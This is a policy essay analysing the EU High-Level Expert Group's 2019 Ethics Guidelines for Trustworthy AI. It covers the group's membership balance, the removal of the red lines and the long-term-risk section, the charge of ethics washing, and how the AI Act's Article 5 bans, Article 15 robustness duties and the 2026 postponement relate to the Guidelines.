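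The critics' numbers need some correction. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry representatives, half the group, by adding lobby associations to the 23 from companies, and they counted ten consumer and civil-rights organisations. Adding Metzinger's figure of 19 academics would give 55 people in a group of 52, so some associations were probably already among the 23. The figure of ten is also too high, because it seems to include public bodies. Breton (2022), answering a European Parliament question for the Commission, split the equivalent ten in the group's final line-up into six from civil society and four from public authorities.

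Access Now wrote that the Commission had appointed a majority of business representatives. On the count above, business had 24 of 52 seats, just short of a majority, but its representatives outnumbered those of consumer, civil-society and union groups by more than three to one, which was Access Now's main point. The balance did not improve later. Breton's figures for the final 50 members are 23 from industry and 17 from academia.

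Seat counts are only a rough measure of influence. Ursula Pachl, BEUC's member of the group, told Klöver and Fanta that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times: by its own AI expert, by the lobby association Digitaleurope, and by the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. She also pointed out that the group had no academic expert on data protection. Small organisations have difficulty finding the staff time to take part, and Access Now asked for funding so that civil-society groups could join the pilot of the assessment list.

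The count of four philosophers depends on who is classed as a philosopher. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* includes Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law who also works on legal philosophy. Klöver and Fanta call Virginia Dignum an ethicist, though she is also a computer scientist. On any of these counts, ethicists were a small minority of the group, which had to write a code of ethics.

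Smuha defended the group's diversity. Its members came from 28 countries and 44% were women. (When the Commission announced the appointments in 2018, AlgorithmWatch counted 22 women among the 52, or 42%; replacing one man with a woman would explain the difference.) She argued that practical guidelines needed engineers, lawyers and companies as well as philosophers, since companies would have to apply them. That is a good reason to include business, but it doesn't explain why business needed three times as many seats as representatives of consumers, workers and citizens.

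Her better argument is that the consensus rule stopped any stakeholder group from imposing its views on the others. That is true, but the rule also favours whoever wants a weaker text, because adding a sentence requires everyone's acceptance and a single member can keep it out by continuing to object. If consensus failed, the group could vote, and 27 votes made a majority. Business was three votes short of that, and civil society was twenty short.

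Business members used this advantage on some issues but not on others. The two largest disputes, over red lines and long-term risks, differed considerably in this respect.

### What happened to the red lines?

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define the red lines. They held several workshops and came up with research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are.

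When the European Commission published the draft in December 2018, these uses were listed under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", with a note that members had not agreed on how far they were a concern. On citizen scoring, the draft warned that large-scale scoring by public authorities endangers people's freedom, "especially" if it is disproportionate or has no legitimate purpose. For scoring in a limited field such as schools, it asked for a transparent procedure and ideally a way to opt out. On autonomous weapons, it backed the European Parliament's call for a common legal position, but also mentioned that such weapons might reduce collateral damage. Much of the softening therefore came before the public saw any text, and the published draft contained no firm bans that could later be deleted.

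The final version went further. It still discusses covert systems, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons, but as examples of concerns in a closing section that also gives examples of AI's benefits. According to Klöver and Fanta, neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in it. Metzinger and Pachl both blamed industry members, and Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, as the main force behind the deletion. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. The published account comes from members who lost the argument, though two of them, from different organisations, gave it independently of the group's official papers. It also doesn't divide the members neatly into industry and non-industry sides, because Bergmann, who helped draw up the list, worked for a company.

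Metzinger's conclusion that the document no longer had any non-negotiable principles is too strong. According to the passage on trade-offs that Smuha quotes, some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and may not be weighed against other interests. Metzinger himself concedes in his slides that some situations may have no ethically acceptable trade-off.

Even so, an absolute principle is a weaker safeguard than a red line. Suppose a city wants to score its residents on their behaviour and give the best scorers priority for public housing. A red line against citizen scoring would rule this out. If the rule is only that dignity is absolute, the city first has to decide whether its scheme violates dignity, and the officials who want the scheme will probably decide that it doesn't. Metzinger was right that the group had lost something important.

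Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned several practices since February 2025, including some on Metzinger and Bergmann's list.

| Use on their list | Draft of December 2018 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | A danger to freedom, especially if disproportionate | Ban where the score leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages |
| Identification by face recognition | Strong concerns unless existing law or core values clearly warrant it | Ban on live identification by police in public places, with exceptions for serious cases |
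| Covert AI systems | People should know, or be able to find out, that they are dealing with AI | Duty to tell people, but no ban |
| Autonomous weapons | Support for a common legal position | No rule, because the Act exempts military systems |

Lawmakers added another ban in 2026. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, it covers AI systems designed to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and its grace period ended on 2 December 2026. Neither use was on the list from the 2018 workshops. A fixed list of red lines will miss some of the worst uses, so it needs regular updates, but that is a poor reason for having no list. Access Now had asked the Commission in 2019 to set red lines in the areas where Europe wanted no AI, and the Act shows that this was possible.

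### Artificial general intelligence and conscious machines

The draft had a short section on three longer-term concerns. The group worried that artificially conscious machines, meaning machines with subjective experience, might suffer. It worried that artificial moral agents, which form their own moral judgements and act on them, could make it hard to hold people responsible for what a machine does. It also worried that artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision might drift away from human values, even if its designers had carefully built those values in.

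Members who favoured including the three scenarios granted that the probability might be very low, but the harm could be very high, and it makes sense to devote some resources to learning more about such a risk. Opponents thought that the scenarios were unrealistic and had no place in guidance for people building systems in 2019. The draft recorded that the members had not reached agreement.

According to Smuha, the consultation responses were split in the same way as the group, and the members were still arguing at their last meeting before they adopted the Guidelines. Most members accepted that long-term risks matter in general but disagreed about whether these three counted. Klöver and Fanta report that Dignum and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. The group removed the section but kept a footnote stating that some see such systems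 as possible long-term risks while many others find them unrealistic.

If that report is accurate, the episode supports Smuha's claim that disagreements often did not follow stakeholder lines. Two academics who work on the ethics of AI objected most strongly to a passage that another academic ethicist wanted, so more seats for ethicists might not have kept it in. It also shows how much influence a single member could have under a consensus rule, since two resignations would have embarrassed the whole group.

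Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, writes that he worked with Metzinger from outside the group on some text near the end of the process, and that none of it made the final version. He shared Metzinger's disappointment and quoted his more exact verdict, that the legal grounding was excellent and the principles acceptable, but that the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies had been destroyed. Metzinger was right about the case studies, since the draft had promised versions of the assessment list for four particular uses of AI and the final version had none.

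Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, wrote that "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" had dismissed artificial consciousness in 2019, and that the topic was now everywhere. Its popularity alone doesn't prove him right. He considers the most immediate danger to be that large numbers of people will come to believe a system is conscious when it very likely isn't. He also stresses that no theory of consciousness is widely accepted, so nobody can say whether a given system is conscious. But he gave this uncertainty as his reason for including the subject, and the group could have kept a paragraph asking for research without endorsing any forecast.

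The case for discussing general AI has become even stronger. The draft's passage began from the premise that all current AI was specific to one domain. That premise is now obsolete, because people use the same general-purpose model to write software, answer medical questions and plan a holiday. The critics were right that long-term risks belonged in the text, but mostly wrong if they blamed industry alone for the passage's removal.

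### "Ethics washing" and the lack of binding force

Metzinger defined ethics washing in his slides as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He wanted rules that are binding, enforceable and democratically legitimate. Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that voluntary guidelines were "far too little", and asked who would be liable when several companies had contributed to a harmful system.

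Smuha replied that this criticism was misdirected. The Commission had asked the group for non-binding guidelines, many binding EU laws already applied to AI, and nobody had declared a pause on new ones. The group had already stated in the draft that the text was no substitute for regulation, and it repeated this in the final version. Smuha is plainly right about the mandate. The critics could fairly blame the Commission for choosing voluntary guidelines, but not the 52 members for producing them.

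Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared the Guidelines would be late. This delay gave companies that wanted no new laws a few more months, whether or not anyone had planned it. But the group's second document, which recommended that the EU consider binding rules, came less than three months after the Guidelines.

Most of the later delay had other causes. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, promised to propose legislation within her first 100 days. On 19 February 2020 the Commission instead published a White Paper, which is a discussion document. Two ethicists from the group wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, so if companies had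 meant the Guidelines to replace regulation, they failed.

Metzinger also called the term "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy, and warned that an unethical company or government with robust AI would do harm more effectively. The group had already heard the first objection in the consultation and had added a paragraph explaining that trust concerns the people and processes around a system as well as the machine. The definition also answers the second objection in principle, since a robust system used for unethical ends isn't trustworthy. But the code is voluntary and nobody checks those ends, so his warning about how companies might use the label was reasonable.

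In 2019 Metzinger accused the Commission of using ethics as decoration for an investment strategy, but by 2021 he sounded milder about the general direction. In an interview with Forschung & Lehre that year, he called the basic European idea exactly right. If people could not trust technology from the United States and China on ethical grounds, he said, trustworthy technology could become Europe's selling point. The two positions are compatible if the European technology really is more ethical, which requires enforceable rules.

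He also called the text "deliberately vague". The group's mandate doesn't excuse this, because non-binding guidance can still be precise. Klöver and Fanta praised the detail but noted that the group asked for explanations of important automated decisions without saying how to provide them, at a time when research on the problem was unfinished. The robustness requirement has the same weakness because it sets no thresholds. With more time, the group could have included worked examples for a few uses.

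### From the 2019 requirement to Article 15

Article 15 of the AI Act turns much of the Guidelines' robustness requirement into law, but only for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. These systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Providers must protect them against attack and make them as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve backup or fail-safe plans similar to the fallback plan in the 2019 Guidelines. The article names data poisoning, as the Guidelines do, and adds tampering with ready-made model components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

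Unlike the Guidelines, the law requires providers to include a system's level of accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions. A customer can therefore compare products and complain if one falls short. The Guidelines recommended indicating how likely errors are, which is more useful when an operator has to judge a single result. Article 15 does not list reproducibility separately. Its closest requirement is that systems perform consistently, which is nearer to what the 2019 text calls reliability.

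"Appropriate" is hardly more precise than the wording of the Guidelines. The supplier of the invented pipeline detector could truthfully declare either that it is right 99% of the time or that only one alarm in eleven is real. A buyer who saw only the first figure would not expect most alarms to be false. The article calls for the "relevant" metrics, but someone still has to decide which metrics are relevant. The main advance on 2019 is that an authority can now dispute the supplier's choice and impose a fine.

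Access Now raised a different problem with robustness. It argued that technology companies like to describe harmful uses of their algorithms as hacks or bugs, when the features that make the algorithms profitable also invite the abuse. An algorithm that promotes whatever keeps people watching may spread false stories while working as its owner intended. More testing against attacks won't help, because there may be no fault to find. The criticism is fair, because the Guidelines define robustness as social as well as technical. Article 15 doesn't address the problem either, and the Act deals with only part of it elsewhere, by banning some kinds of harmful manipulation.

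### When will the duties apply?

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that, the EU published an amendment postponing them, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A provider of a hiring system therefore has no duty under Article 15 until more than eight and a half years after the Guidelines came out.

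The amendment did not suspend the rest of the Act. The bans in Article 5 remain in force, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that national market surveillance authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, although some member states had yet to set up these authorities.

Missing standards were a main reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard, is presumed to comply with the law. In July 2026 the European standardisation committee had yet to publish the standards for the high-risk duties. According to Data Protection Report, the delay should give it time to do so. Until then, a provider preparing for Article 15 must work out alone what level of accuracy is appropriate and which attacks to test for, as readers of the Guidelines had to in 2019. The standards could settle some of this, for instance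 by specifying which error rates the maker of a fault detector must report. The standard-writers will then face the same problem as the expert group over who gets a seat, including whether the small firms that Sharkov considers under-represented get one.
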